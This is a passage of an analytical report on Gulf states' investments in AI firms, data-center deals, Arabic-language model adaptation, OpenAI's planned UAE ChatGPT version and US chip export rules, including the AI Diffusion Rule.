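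The parties announced Microsoft's stake in G42, G42's move to Azure and the assurance agreement together, and these terms depend closely on one another. Microsoft's data centers are less clearly part of the exchange. The company had run cloud data centers in the UAE since 2019, and in the 2024 announcement it did not promise a number of chips or megawatts in return for its stake. The $1.5 billion seems to have secured G42's choice of technology and its acceptance of American security rules, which made it easier for Washington to approve the chips.

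Emirati money has also gone into the United States alongside Microsoft's. In September 2024 Microsoft, the Emirati state-backed fund MGX and the asset manager BlackRock started an infrastructure partnership, which later helped buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that the buyers have completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expand the business. The partnership began five months after the G42 deal, and the same Emirati officials have influence over both G42 and MGX. But BlackRock had its own good reasons to want a large cloud company and a rich fund as partners.

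### Humain and xAI

Humain and xAI agreed on a data center before Humain bought any shares. On November 19, 2025, HUMAIN (2025) announced a framework agreement under which the companies would design, build and operate data centers in Saudi Arabia and make xAI's Grok models available there. Musk gave the size as 500 megawatts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). He said the first phase would be 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

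Fifty megawatts would power 20,000 to 26,000 Blackwell chips, while 500 megawatts would power 200,000 or more, so the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for Humain that week were enough for the first phase but not for the whole project. xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025) gives no capacity, cost or completion date.

xAI also promised to deploy Grok nationwide, as a "unified national AI layer" for every public and private entity in the kingdom. Musk called this the first partnership to deploy Grok across an entire country. The promise resembles OpenAI's plan to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" in the UAE, and it is just as vague, since xAI did not say who would pay or how many people would use the product.

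The investment followed in February 2026, when Humain announced that it had put $3 billion into xAI's latest funding round. Musk's SpaceX had bought xAI earlier that month, so Humain's xAI shares became SpaceX shares. Humain said it had become "a significant minority shareholder" in xAI, but Bloomberg estimated its stake in the merged company at 0.24 percent, according to EnterpriseAM. At the merged company's value of $1.25 trillion, that stake was worth $3 billion, the amount Humain had paid. If xAI accounted for $250 billion of that value, as the press reported, Humain had owned about 1.2 percent of xAI before the merger.

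Humain said the investment "builds on" the data-center partnership, but did not say that either depended on the other. MGX also took part in the $20 billion round, and xAI named Qatar's QIA as an investor, so buying xAI shares did not require a partnership like Humain's. xAI had also signed its Saudi agreement before Humain's investment was public. But the agreement and the investment came only three months apart, and the parties may well have discussed them together. It looks as though each step made the next one easier, with no contract joining them.

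The merger probably weakened whatever influence the shares gave Humain, because a holder of 0.24 percent of SpaceX has little say over where SpaceX's AI division puts its computers. SpaceX also rents out computing capacity, and MGX's directors noted in October 2026 that SpaceX's revenue from this was growing faster, according to Varghese. A company with capacity to rent out needs a Saudi site less than a start-up short of chips does, though it could also rent out Saudi capacity.

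EnterpriseAM reported that Humain set aside 50 megawatts of equipment, due from mid-2027, for an unnamed American client in its October 2026 order from Nvidia. The first phase that Musk described is the same size, but 50 megawatts is a common project size, and the client could be a company other than Musk's.

### Humain and Luma AI

Luma's deal put the investment and the move to Saudi Arabia in one agreement. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD, also described the financing and the strategic partnership on the Saudi cluster as one piece of work.

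Humain's money also matters more to Luma than to xAI. Based on Luma's valuation, the investors in its $900 million round together bought up to about 22 percent of the company. The parties did not publish Humain's stake, but it was probably much larger than the 1.2 percent it had held in xAI.

Luma's funding round was too small to pay for the computing capacity that came with it. At $30 billion per gigawatt, Project Halo's 2 gigawatts would cost $60 billion, and the 100 megawatts that Luma takes first would cost $3 billion. Humain's venture with AMD, which Middle East AI News put at $10 billion, has to finance the machines, and Luma rents them.

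By a rough estimate, Luma's whole funding round would cover about a year's rent on 100 megawatts of computing capacity, so much of the new money could go back to the kingdom. At 1.9 to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, 100 megawatts would power 40,000 to 53,000 chips. Renting all of them around the clock at $2 per chip per hour would cost $700 million to $930 million a year. The actual price is not public, and Luma may start with far less than its full allotment. But the estimate suggests that Luma will need either fast-growing revenue or more investment to become the large tenant that Humain wants.

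Martin called Luma the "primary customer" of Project Halo, a bigger role than the companies' joint announcement gave it. A primary customer of a 2-gigawatt cluster would rent at least several hundred megawatts, far more than Luma could pay for at its current size.

According to Luma AI's *AGI is multimodal and reality is the dataset of AGI* (2025), the companies planned to start installing equipment for training and inference in the first quarter of 2026 and finish by 2028–29. In February 2026 Jain told Semafor that Luma would begin using Saudi capacity within weeks. The same month, Luma AI (2026) announced its Riyadh office and said the advertising group Publicis had chosen Luma as its preferred AI creative partner in the region. Luma kept its promises about a local office and local business early, but its far bigger promise to move most of its computing can't be judged until the end of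 the decade.

### Saudi Arabia's deals with Groq and Amazon

Groq, an American company unrelated to xAI's Grok, designs inference chips. In February 2025 it announced a $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia to expand the computing it provides there. Groq already had a cluster in Dammam, built with the digital subsidiary of Aramco, the state oil company.

Saudi Arabia's commitment to Groq was for equipment and services, so Groq stood to gain revenue without having to give up shares. The money was tied to the location because the kingdom was paying for machines on its own territory. That makes the deal an ordinary purchase rather than an investment made in exchange for localization.

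The arrangement also shows a risk of relying on a small supplier. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff. Groq remained a separate company, but some of the people who had designed the chips used in Dammam now worked for the largest maker of AI chips. The kingdom's purchase contract gave it no vote on that decision, and a small stake would probably not have changed the decision.

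Amazon put its own money into Saudi Arabia. In May 2025 Amazon and Humain announced plans to invest more than $5 billion in a partnership that included an "AI Zone" in the kingdom. That November the two companies and Nvidia agreed to put 150,000 Nvidia chips, including some GB300s, in the zone in Riyadh, according to Fortune (2025). If all were Blackwell chips, they would need about 285 to 375 megawatts of power.

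The figures of $5 billion and 150,000 chips are hard to reconcile. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, 150,000 Blackwell chips would cost $4.5 billion to $6 billion, before buildings, power or networks. Either the companies expect to spend much more than $5 billion, or many of the chips will be cheaper models.

Amazon's separate Saudi cloud region, a group of data centers for ordinary cloud customers, is due to open by the end of 2026, according to The National. Amazon announced it in 2024, before Humain existed, so an investment by Humain cannot explain it. Large Saudi customers and the kingdom's rules on where companies may store data are more likely reasons. Amazon and Nvidia, which are both helping to fill Humain's data centers, have also invested in Luma AI, as has Humain.

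The xAI, Luma and Amazon announcements all came during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025. On that trip he raised the kingdom's pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion, Martin reported. The pledge covers the whole economy, and Humain's $3 billion in xAI would be 0.3 percent of it. Under the terms that the two governments announced, Saudi Arabia can build more data centers at home without owing the United States more investment, whereas the UAE's matched investment grows with the size of its data centers.

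### Qatar's infrastructure venture and its shares in AI firms

Qatar has kept its infrastructure spending separate from its shares in AI developers. In December 2025 Qai, an AI company that QIA had just set up, and Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, announced a $20 billion joint venture to build AI infrastructure. The venture covers Qatar and selected foreign markets, so Qatar itself will get only part of the $20 billion.

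Qatar and Brookfield both put capital into the venture. Qatar gains a partner experienced in building and financing large projects, and Brookfield gains a state investor and access to a country with cheap natural gas. Neither develops AI models, so the venture has to find tenants, as Humain did with Luma.

QIA owns shares in companies that could be tenants, including xAI and Anthropic. According to EnterpriseAM, QIA is one of Anthropic's known backers, but no Gulf investor owns the 5 percent that would require Anthropic to name it in its October 2026 stock-market filing. The filing mentions the Gulf only where it covers the sale of securities. A commitment to rent a large data center in Qatar would normally be important enough to appear in such a document, so the filing is fairly good evidence against one. The filing cannot rule out a promise to open a small office or hire a few people in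 Doha, because that would be too minor to require disclosure.

In 2024 QIA started a $1 billion program that invests in venture-capital funds to draw fund managers and start-ups to Qatar. That approach suits small investment firms because they can open an office cheaply and QIA may be one of their largest investors. Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in a single round in 2026, can more easily do without any one investor.

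### What the comparison shows

The table includes Stargate UAE for comparison. The "degree of linkage" entries show how firmly the announced terms tie the money to the local element.

| Deal | Direction of capital | Local element | Degree of linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | Microsoft to G42 ($1.5 billion); G42 pays for Azure | G42's systems move to Azure; Microsoft data centers and staff | Tight for Azure and the security terms, loose for the data centers |
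| Humain and Luma AI | Humain and others to Luma ($900 million); Luma pays for computing | Much of Luma's computing; Riyadh office | Tight, in one agreement |
| Humain and xAI | Humain to xAI ($3 billion) | Planned data centers of 500 MW or more; Grok nationwide | Loose, with two announcements three months apart |
| Saudi Arabia and Groq | Saudi Arabia to Groq ($1.5 billion commitment) | Inference computing in Dammam | Complete, but as a purchase |
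| Amazon and Humain | Both companies into Saudi facilities (more than $5 billion) | Riyadh AI Zone | No investment in Amazon to link |
| Qai and Brookfield | Both companies into the venture ($20 billion) | The part of the venture located in Qatar | Built into the venture, with no AI developer |
| QIA and Anthropic | QIA to Anthropic | None in Anthropic's stock-market filing | No link in the filing |
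| Stargate UAE | Emirati entities to data centers in Abu Dhabi and the United States | 1 GW cluster, with the first 200 MW planned for 2026 | Tight between governments, loose for MGX's shares in OpenAI |

When a Gulf state buys shares in an AI developer, the deal is tied more closely to local facilities if the developer depends more on that investor. Luma was small, short of computing power and selling up to about a fifth of the company, and it agreed to move much of its infrastructure. xAI sold Humain about 1 percent and made its Saudi plans in a separate agreement. Anthropic has many investors to choose from. Ordinary bargaining would produce this pattern, but with only three cases, other differences between the companies could also explain it.

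OpenAI is an exception to this pattern because it is one of the largest developers and still joined a deal that ties investment to facilities. In that deal, the firm link between investment and facilities comes from the framework between the two governments, not from the UAE's shares in OpenAI.

Gulf investment also does not seem necessary to bring large amounts of computing to the region. Microsoft expects to spend $10.1 billion of its own money on data centers and other capital projects in the UAE by 2029, more than twice the combined value of Humain's xAI investment and the entire Luma round. Amazon is building in Saudi Arabia without Humain as a shareholder. Both companies already had cloud customers in the region and enough cash to build. State money matters more to a developer such as Luma, which must raise money before it can rent computing at this scale.

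Humain's preliminary agreement with Nebius, which involves no shares, fits this explanation. Humain has also said that it wants to rely less on money from its shareholder, the PIF, EnterpriseAM reported. If tenants keep coming without an investment, Humain will have less reason to attract them by investing, as it did with Luma.

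## What do Arabic-language models and local offices add?

Several of the Gulf deals cover products as well as buildings. Humain and Luma plan models trained on Arabic data, xAI promised Grok to all of Saudi Arabia, and OpenAI offered partner governments a ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. The value of these promises depends on how badly the standard products work in Arabic, and on whether the Gulf states could adapt them on their own.

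### Why Arabic has been harder

In 2023 Mohamed Seghier, a biomedical engineering professor in Abu Dhabi, asked ChatGPT in English and in Arabic about a well-known phenomenon in neuroscience. He told Khalifa University (2023) that the English answer was excellent, "but nothing made sense in the Arabic one."

Later models did much better but still scored lower in Arabic than in English. MMLU-ProX, a 2025 test, uses the same difficult multiple-choice questions in many languages. Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 14.7 percentage points lower in Arabic than in English, Google's Gemma 3 scored 7.8 points lower and Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 6.9 points lower. *Jais 3* (2026), the developers' own technical report on the newest generation of Jais, Abu Dhabi's best-known family of Arabic models, cites these figures.

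One cause is a shortage of Arabic text. Models read and write in *tokens*, chunks of text that may be a whole word or part of one. The Jais team extracted the Arabic from 83 snapshots of the web taken between 2013 and 2024 and had 28.4 billion tokens left after cleaning. Literature, poetry and news added 9.7 billion. The general-purpose models that the team started from had trained on up to 22 trillion tokens, nearly 600 times the Arabic total.

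Developers also throw away good Arabic by accident, because they tune their cleaning rules on English web pages. One of the Jais team's filters deleted dialect documents because its list of offensive words matched parts of ordinary words, such as *zabūn*, "customer". A standard set of rules removed 34 percent of a collection of Arabic with full vowel marks, while rules written for that collection removed less than 1 percent.

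Arabic text can also cost more to process. A *tokenizer* is the program that cuts text into tokens, and one trained mostly on English cuts Arabic words into many small pieces. The Jais team measured 4.17 tokens per Arabic word with cl100k, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4, and 1.86 with its own. AI companies usually charge by the token, so at the same price per token, an Arabic document would cost 2.2 times as much to process with cl100k. A model that can hold 128,000 tokens at once would have room for about 31,000 Arabic words with cl100k and 69,000 with the Jais tokenizer.

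This disadvantage has shrunk. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, which cut an Arabic sentence in the company's own example from 53 tokens to 26. If that sentence is typical, OpenAI's models now use a little over 2 tokens per Arabic word, close to the Jais figure.

Dialects have been harder to model. Arabic speakers write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic but talk in regional dialects, which they also use online, sometimes in Latin letters. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's new Arabic AI can understand dialects, retain English terms* (2026) gives the example of a government meeting in Emirati Arabic that moves between local expressions, formal language and English technical terms. In The National's *Talking your language* (2026), a Jais researcher says that Gulf dialects are especially short of public data and that open models tend to revert to standard Arabic when developers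 ask for dialect.

Researchers at IBM and two Abu Dhabi universities built *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) by manually translating about 3,000 exam questions into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. Scores for the 19 open models they tested varied widely by dialect. The models were small, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, so the results do not describe the best products on sale. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) also reported weaker results in dialect than in standard Arabic, on cultural reasoning and translation.

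The Jais team's tests of one of its own small models suggest that more computing can make up for part of the weakness in dialect. When the model answered quickly, it scored 76.5 percent on a standard English exam and 60.9 percent on a dialect exam. When it reasoned at length, it scored 82.1 and 75.4 percent. The gap fell from about 16 points to about 7, though the comparison is approximate because the dialect questions come from a corrected subset of the English ones. Long reasoning uses many more tokens, so a dialect speaker who wants nearly the quality of a quick English answer would pay more or wait longer.

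### Four ways to adapt a model

Developers can work on a model's Arabic at four points, from the start of training to when a user types a question. Working on it earlier lets them change more but costs more.

Training from scratch gives developers control of everything, including the tokenizer. The Jais team trained the previous generation of its models this way, using 624 billion Arabic tokens and about 1.6 trillion tokens of other text, according to *Jais 2* (2026). The other text was included partly to improve the models' Arabic. In trials with smaller models, 1.5 parts of English to one part of Arabic gave better Arabic results than equal parts, because the model carried over general knowledge from English.

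In *continued training*, developers train a finished model further on new text. Jais 3 starts from K2 Horizon, a family of general models from the same Abu Dhabi institute, and adds 201.5 billion tokens of training. A quarter of these tokens repeat material from K2 Horizon's training to preserve the model's English, coding and reasoning. The team compared repeat shares of 10, 25 and 50 percent, and 25 percent gave the best balance.

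Natural Arabic from the web and literature made up only 19 percent of this run. Another 44 percent was translated or machine-written. For the dialect portion, GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, translated English conversations into each dialect, Jais 2 wrote a second version, and another model graded both. So a model that Abu Dhabi presents as a national achievement learned some of its spoken Arabic from a Chinese system. The team needed no permission to do this because GLM-5 is open to download.

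*Fine-tuning* trains the model on examples of the conversations its developers want. The Jais team used 22 million examples, including questions on Islamic inheritance law, poetry and the UAE. Fine-tuning can set the dialect, the tone and the subjects a model will refuse to discuss, but it is a poor way to add large amounts of new knowledge.

*System instructions* are text that a chatbot's operator places before the user's question, such as an order to answer in Gulf Arabic and follow UAE law. They take effect immediately, without changing the model's weights. They cannot add a dialect that the model lacks, and users can sometimes get a model to ignore them.

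| Method | What changes | Example | Amount of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Everything, including the tokenizer | Jais 2 | 2.2 trillion tokens |
| Continued training | The weights of an existing model | Jais 3 | 201.5 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, mostly to change behavior | A later stage of Jais 3 | 41 billion tokens |
| System instructions | Only the text the model sees first | Any chatbot operator | None |

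None of the four needs chips inside the country. A developer can train a model wherever it has machines, then copy the finished weights elsewhere. The Jais team trained Jais 2 on Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, supercomputers that the American chip company Cerebras built with G42. The first is in Santa Clara, California. Local computing becomes necessary when the law or the data's owner forbids sending the data abroad, whether to train a model or to answer questions.

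Continued training also needs too little computing to justify a campus. The main stage for the largest Jais 3 model took 76,900 chip-hours on Nvidia's H200, an older chip than Blackwell. A thousand H200s would finish in a little over three days and cost about $150,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. These figures exclude data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of K2 Horizon itself, which used about 75 times as many tokens. But the first stage of Stargate UAE could power up to 100,000 chips, far more than Arabic adaptation would need.

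Hosting a model locally and adapting it are separate decisions. ADNOC's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI keeps inference in the UAE, but its main uses, oil-field planning and valuation, do not depend on better Arabic. K2 Horizon was developed largely in Abu Dhabi, but customers can also use it through Amazon's cloud and Nebius, according to MBZUAI, the university that houses the institute.

Microsoft and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, built a model called Seraj by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on Arabic text about language, culture and safety. G42's Core42 sells access to it on its own platform. Inception42 described a "significant enhancement" in Arabic but gave no scores. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so customers get better Arabic on top of older general abilities.

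Seraj depended on a license that Gulf states could not replace with more computing power. Anyone can download and adapt gpt-oss, a pair of open models that OpenAI released in August 2025, but OpenAI keeps the weights of closed models such as GPT-4.1 private, so only it and partners it trusts, such as Microsoft, can train them further. Gulf governments therefore have a reason to want a relationship with OpenAI even if they already have the chips.

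### Falcon, Jais and ALLaM against foreign models

The Gulf's own models come from state-backed institutions. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research center, makes Falcon. MBZUAI and G42 develop Jais with Cerebras. ALLaM began at Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority and now belongs to Humain, which uses it in a chat app. Qatar has a smaller effort called Fanar.

Arabic-language models are hard to compare because most developers choose their own tests. Many Arabic leaderboards use multiple-choice questions and check which option the model assigns the highest probability, instead of having it write an answer. That method suits older models better than current ones, which write out their reasoning before answering.

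Falcon-H1-Arabic, from 2026, comes in versions with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* describes a combination of the usual design and a second mechanism, Mamba, that processes very long texts with less computation. *Jais vs ALLaM vs Falcon*, on the unsigned website Arabic Agentic AI, reports scores of 75.36 percent for the largest version and 61.87 percent for the smallest, apparently on a multiple-choice leaderboard. Without a better source, these figures are only a rough guide.

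The developers of Jais 3 published far more. They had each model answer in its own words and another model grade the answers. They also cleaned up 15 existing tests, removing a question only if Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all found a serious fault in it. One faulty answer key, for example, gave NATO 15 members. This removed 5.3 percent of all questions and 18 percent of those in a medical test, on which the largest Jais model's score then rose by almost 14 points.

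| Model and date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 (2025) | The same multiple-choice questions in Arabic and English | 14.7, 7.8 and 6.9 points lower in Arabic |
| Falcon-H1-Arabic, 34 billion parameters (2026) | Apparently a multiple-choice leaderboard | 75.4 percent, from an unsigned source |
| Jais 3 and Gemma 4, about 32 billion parameters each (November 2026) | The Jais team's tests | 83.1 for Jais, 82.6 for Gemma |
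| Jais 3, 375 billion parameters (November 2026) | 1,000 Arabic requests with exact conditions, such as using three Arabic commas | 94–95 percent |

The last result makes Jais look better than it is. In the final stage of training, the team rewarded the model for meeting the same types of conditions as the test sets, and checked them with the test's own software. The model never saw the test questions, and it did learn the skill, since its score was 83.7 percent before that stage. But competitors did not have this training. On the broader score, Gemma 4 trails by only half a point, even though Google did not build it specifically for Arabic.

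Adaptation's clearest gain is over its starting point, the K2 Horizon models, which Jais 3 models of the same size beat by an average of 9 to 35 points on Arabic tests. Against foreign models, Jais 3 has its largest lead at small sizes, which suit a phone or an office server. The developers call the largest model competitive with Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range Anthropic model, but acknowledge that it trails the strongest models. In October, WAM's *MBZUAI, Inception42 launch Jais 3 Arabic AI models* (2026) relayed a bolder claim, that the largest Jais 3 leads open models on tasks that require several steps and software tools. According to the technical report a month later, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models and the closed American models lead most of those tests among larger models.

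Jais 3 stands out for declining to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. When reasoning at length, it declined to answer more than 68 percent of the factual questions in Arabic that it did not get right, compared with less than 2 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. The drawback is that Jais attempts fewer questions. It also rarely declines when it responds quickly.

On this evidence, a foreign model is still the better choice for a ministry that wants the most capable assistant. Jais's advantage is that anyone can download its weights and run them, so no American company can withdraw the service or change the model's behavior overnight. The case for ALLaM is weaker, because earlier Arabic models, including ALLaM and Fanar, failed almost every multi-step task in the Jais team's comparisons. The Jais team is a competitor, but it published its evaluation code.

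### The UAE version of ChatGPT

Albergotti (*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, 2026) reported in February that OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government that would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI officials confirmed that the government would be the user, but the two sides were still settling the details.

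OpenAI planned to fine-tune an existing model because retraining one for each country would cost too much. Much of the dialect is already in the original training text, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to use it.

Issandr Amrani (2026), a writer on Middle Eastern politics, found it odd that the UAE would not use its own models, "even if they are not as advanced". A possible reason, based on the technical results, is that a government gains a lot from the strongest models when it wants software to carry out long tasks. Albergotti wrote that only the United States and China can build those models. The UAE can also use both ChatGPT for difficult work and Jais where it wants full control.

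Emirati law and OpenAI's own rules together determine what the public ChatGPT says in the UAE. OpenAI explained its policy in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published on the day of Albergotti's report. When the law requires OpenAI to omit something, the company says it will tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why. A local version may sound different, but OpenAI promises that it will not change the facts or slant their presentation. OpenAI also bars all customers from using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation.

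OpenAI's promise about facts covers only products that it provides directly to consumers, and a chatbot that G42 helps build for ministries may not count as one. OpenAI's pledge never to use system instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose likewise covers its own products, such as ChatGPT. The rules for all customers would still apply to the ministries' chatbot, but it could describe the monarchy favorably in every answer without anyone being able to show that it was manipulating people.

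The exception for local law is also wide. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, bars localization from overriding the main rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law makes it an offense to publish material online that harms the state's reputation or to spread false news that contradicts official announcements. OpenAI could comply with that law, flag each omission as promised, and still leave users without most criticism of the government.

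Critics disagree about how much this matters. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* treats the project as evidence that a model carries the values of whoever adjusts it. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, because users can trick a chatbot into ignoring its limits or run an open model on their own phones. He sees bad press as the immediate danger for OpenAI. His argument holds better for the public than for officials, who will mostly use the tool their ministry gives them and may pass its answers on to citizens.

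OpenAI had financial reasons to be accommodating. MGX had bought shares in the company in October 2025, and when the report appeared Altman was seeking up to $50 billion more, for which Abu Dhabi was a likely source. Albergotti did not report that OpenAI agreed to any content rule in exchange for money. OpenAI's policy statement named only Estonia, where it was testing a version for students, and the Emirati state news agency's account of the four agreements OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 does not mention a custom chatbot. The project existed in February, but it is unclear whether ministries are using the resulting chatbot.

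### Offices, training and start-up funds

OpenAI's interest in the Gulf market predates both the large investments and the creation of MGX. In October 2023 it agreed with G42 to bring its models to Emirati banks, energy companies and hospitals, and Altman spoke of solutions that "resonate with the nuances of the region", according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT creator OpenAI partners with Abu Dhabi’s G42*. Ordinary sales can therefore explain some local adaptation without any request from investors.

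Luma's Riyadh headquarters is the clearest case of an AI developer opening an office alongside a Gulf investment, though the Saudi contracting rule gave the company another reason to open it.

Gulf money pays for some offices abroad. MBZUAI set up its Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025, and the institute now employs researchers in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. This helps the UAE hire people who will not move to the Gulf, but it also puts some of the skilled jobs behind the country's own models in California and France.

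The largest training programs have little connection to AI firms' investors. MBZUAI is training 80,000 federal employees to work with AI agents under an agreement with the government's human-resources authority. Microsoft, which invested in G42 and received no Gulf money in that deal, has promised to teach AI skills to one million people in the UAE by 2027. Both figures count people trained, most of whom presumably already have jobs or are still students.

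Start-up funds come closer to being a deal term. Microsoft and G42 promised in 2024 to support one. OpenAI's general offer to governments also included one, but the terms announced for the UAE did not. A joint fund would have been cheap compared with a gigawatt of computing, so its absence suggests that neither side treated it as important.

Figures for jobs are much rarer than figures for money, but Microsoft's UAE budget gives an upper limit on its jobs there. The company plans $2.4 billion of local operating expenses and cost of goods sold from 2026 to 2029, or $600 million a year. If all of it went to staff who cost $150,000 each, it would pay for 4,000 people. The real number must be well below that, because the budget also covers other business costs.

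## How do US export rules decide which deals can happen?

A Gulf government can train its officials, adapt a model or build a data center without US permission, but it needs permission to equip the data center with Nvidia's or AMD's best chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of sensitive technology, decides who may receive these chips. In January 2025 BIS set numerical limits on chip exports to most of the world. By July 2026 it had dropped those limits and written a list of approved buyers for one Gulf state, the UAE.

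### Why a Gulf data center needs permission

An *export license* is the government's permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer for a named use. US rules apply to AI chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them and ships them straight to Abu Dhabi. A chip made abroad falls under US export law if certain American technology or software was used to make the chip or the factory's essential equipment. Nvidia's and AMD's data-center chips meet this test. The rules still apply after delivery, so passing the chips from one company to another inside the UAE can require permission too.

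Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the destination. BIS puts countries into lettered groups, with close partners in A:5 and countries that raise particular concerns in the D groups. Until July 2026 the UAE was in D:3, for chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, for missile technology, according to BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register. BIS requires licenses for advanced chips bound for D:4 countries, so the UAE needed permission to buy AI processors because of a list meant to control missiles. Saudi Arabia and Qatar were also on that list. The US government's main concern about AI chips in the Gulf, however, was that the hardware or access to it would reach China.

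### The AI Diffusion Rule

The outgoing Biden administration tried to put the whole world under one system of export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) took effect on January 13, a week before President Trump's inauguration, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. In the rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS said it expected advanced models to help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction and to support cyberattacks. It also expected large economic benefits where vetted organizations ran the models securely.

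The rule required a license to export advanced chips to any country. BIS would normally approve exports to 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, and refuse them to China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. It set quotas for a middle group that included the Gulf states and most of the world.

BIS measured the quotas in *total processing performance*, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Each country in the middle group had 790 million units for 2025 to 2027, which the law firm Perkins Coie equated with about 50,000 high-end chips. That is 15,800 units per chip, the score of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI processor of 2023. A Blackwell chip scores at least two and a half times as high, so 20,000 of them would have used up a country's quota.

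| Limit in the Diffusion Rule | Units | H100 chips | Blackwell chips, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's yearly purchases without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 700 |
| One country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| One country that gave Washington security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| One vetted company in one country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 127,000 |

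The small-purchase exemption covered "the overwhelming majority of chip orders", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but it was too small for a data-center campus. The ordinary country quota was also too small, since its 20,000 Blackwell chips would need only 40 to 50 megawatts, about a quarter of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage.

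A Gulf company such as G42 could have done much better by applying for the separate allowance in the last row. That allowance of 127,000 chips would have filled the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, but only a quarter to a third of the full gigawatt. The company could qualify only if its government had an arrangement with Washington. It also had to have no ties to the Chinese military, prove that it no longer depended on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment, and ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship or arbitrary surveillance.

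A US company could get one approval to build almost anywhere, within limits based on its own size. It had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. A company with 10 gigawatts worldwide could have installed about 700 megawatts in the UAE. To own all of Stargate UAE, it would have needed about 14 gigawatts worldwide, including at least 7 in the United States.

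The UAE's matched investment uses a much lower ratio of one to one. The Diffusion Rule required no Gulf money, but the American company had to build in the United States.

### The rule's control on model weights

BIS also put an export control on model weights for the first time. It applied only to closed models and, according to the National Law Review, covered those trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. The threshold could rise, because BIS exempted any model trained with less computing than needed to match the best open-weight model.

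Sending controlled weights to any country required a license, and BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and the 18 allies. A company based in one of those 19 countries could keep weights in the Gulf without a license if the building met security standards. These included storing the weights on machines that no other organization used and limiting how fast data could leave them. OpenAI could therefore have run a frontier model in Abu Dhabi on machines that it or Oracle controlled, but it would have had little chance of getting a license to give the weights to G42.

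The control would also have covered models made in the Gulf. If G42 had trained a closed model of that size on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi, it would have needed a US license to send the weights abroad.

Vetted operators needed BIS's permission to train controlled models outside the United States and the 18 allies. Without that permission, they could still run inference freely in other countries and fine-tune a controlled model there using up to a quarter of its original training compute. Under these terms, a Gulf campus could have served and adapted American frontier models, while the largest training runs stayed in the United States and allied countries.

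### What happened after the rescission

None of these limits took effect for a Gulf shipment. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, stop enforcing it in the meantime and write a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. On May 15, Trump unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi.

A legal opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026) found that the announcement had only started to rescind the rule, which stays in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS completes the process. On July 14, 2026, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). That month, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) complained that dropping the worldwide license requirement had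 also weakened checks on chip factories, which could again produce chips for unvetted middlemen.

The rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule removed the UAE's chip quotas but left in place the older license requirement for D:4 countries. Washington could now approve any number of chips, refuse them all, or ask for something in return, whereas under a general rule the UAE would have known in advance what it could buy.

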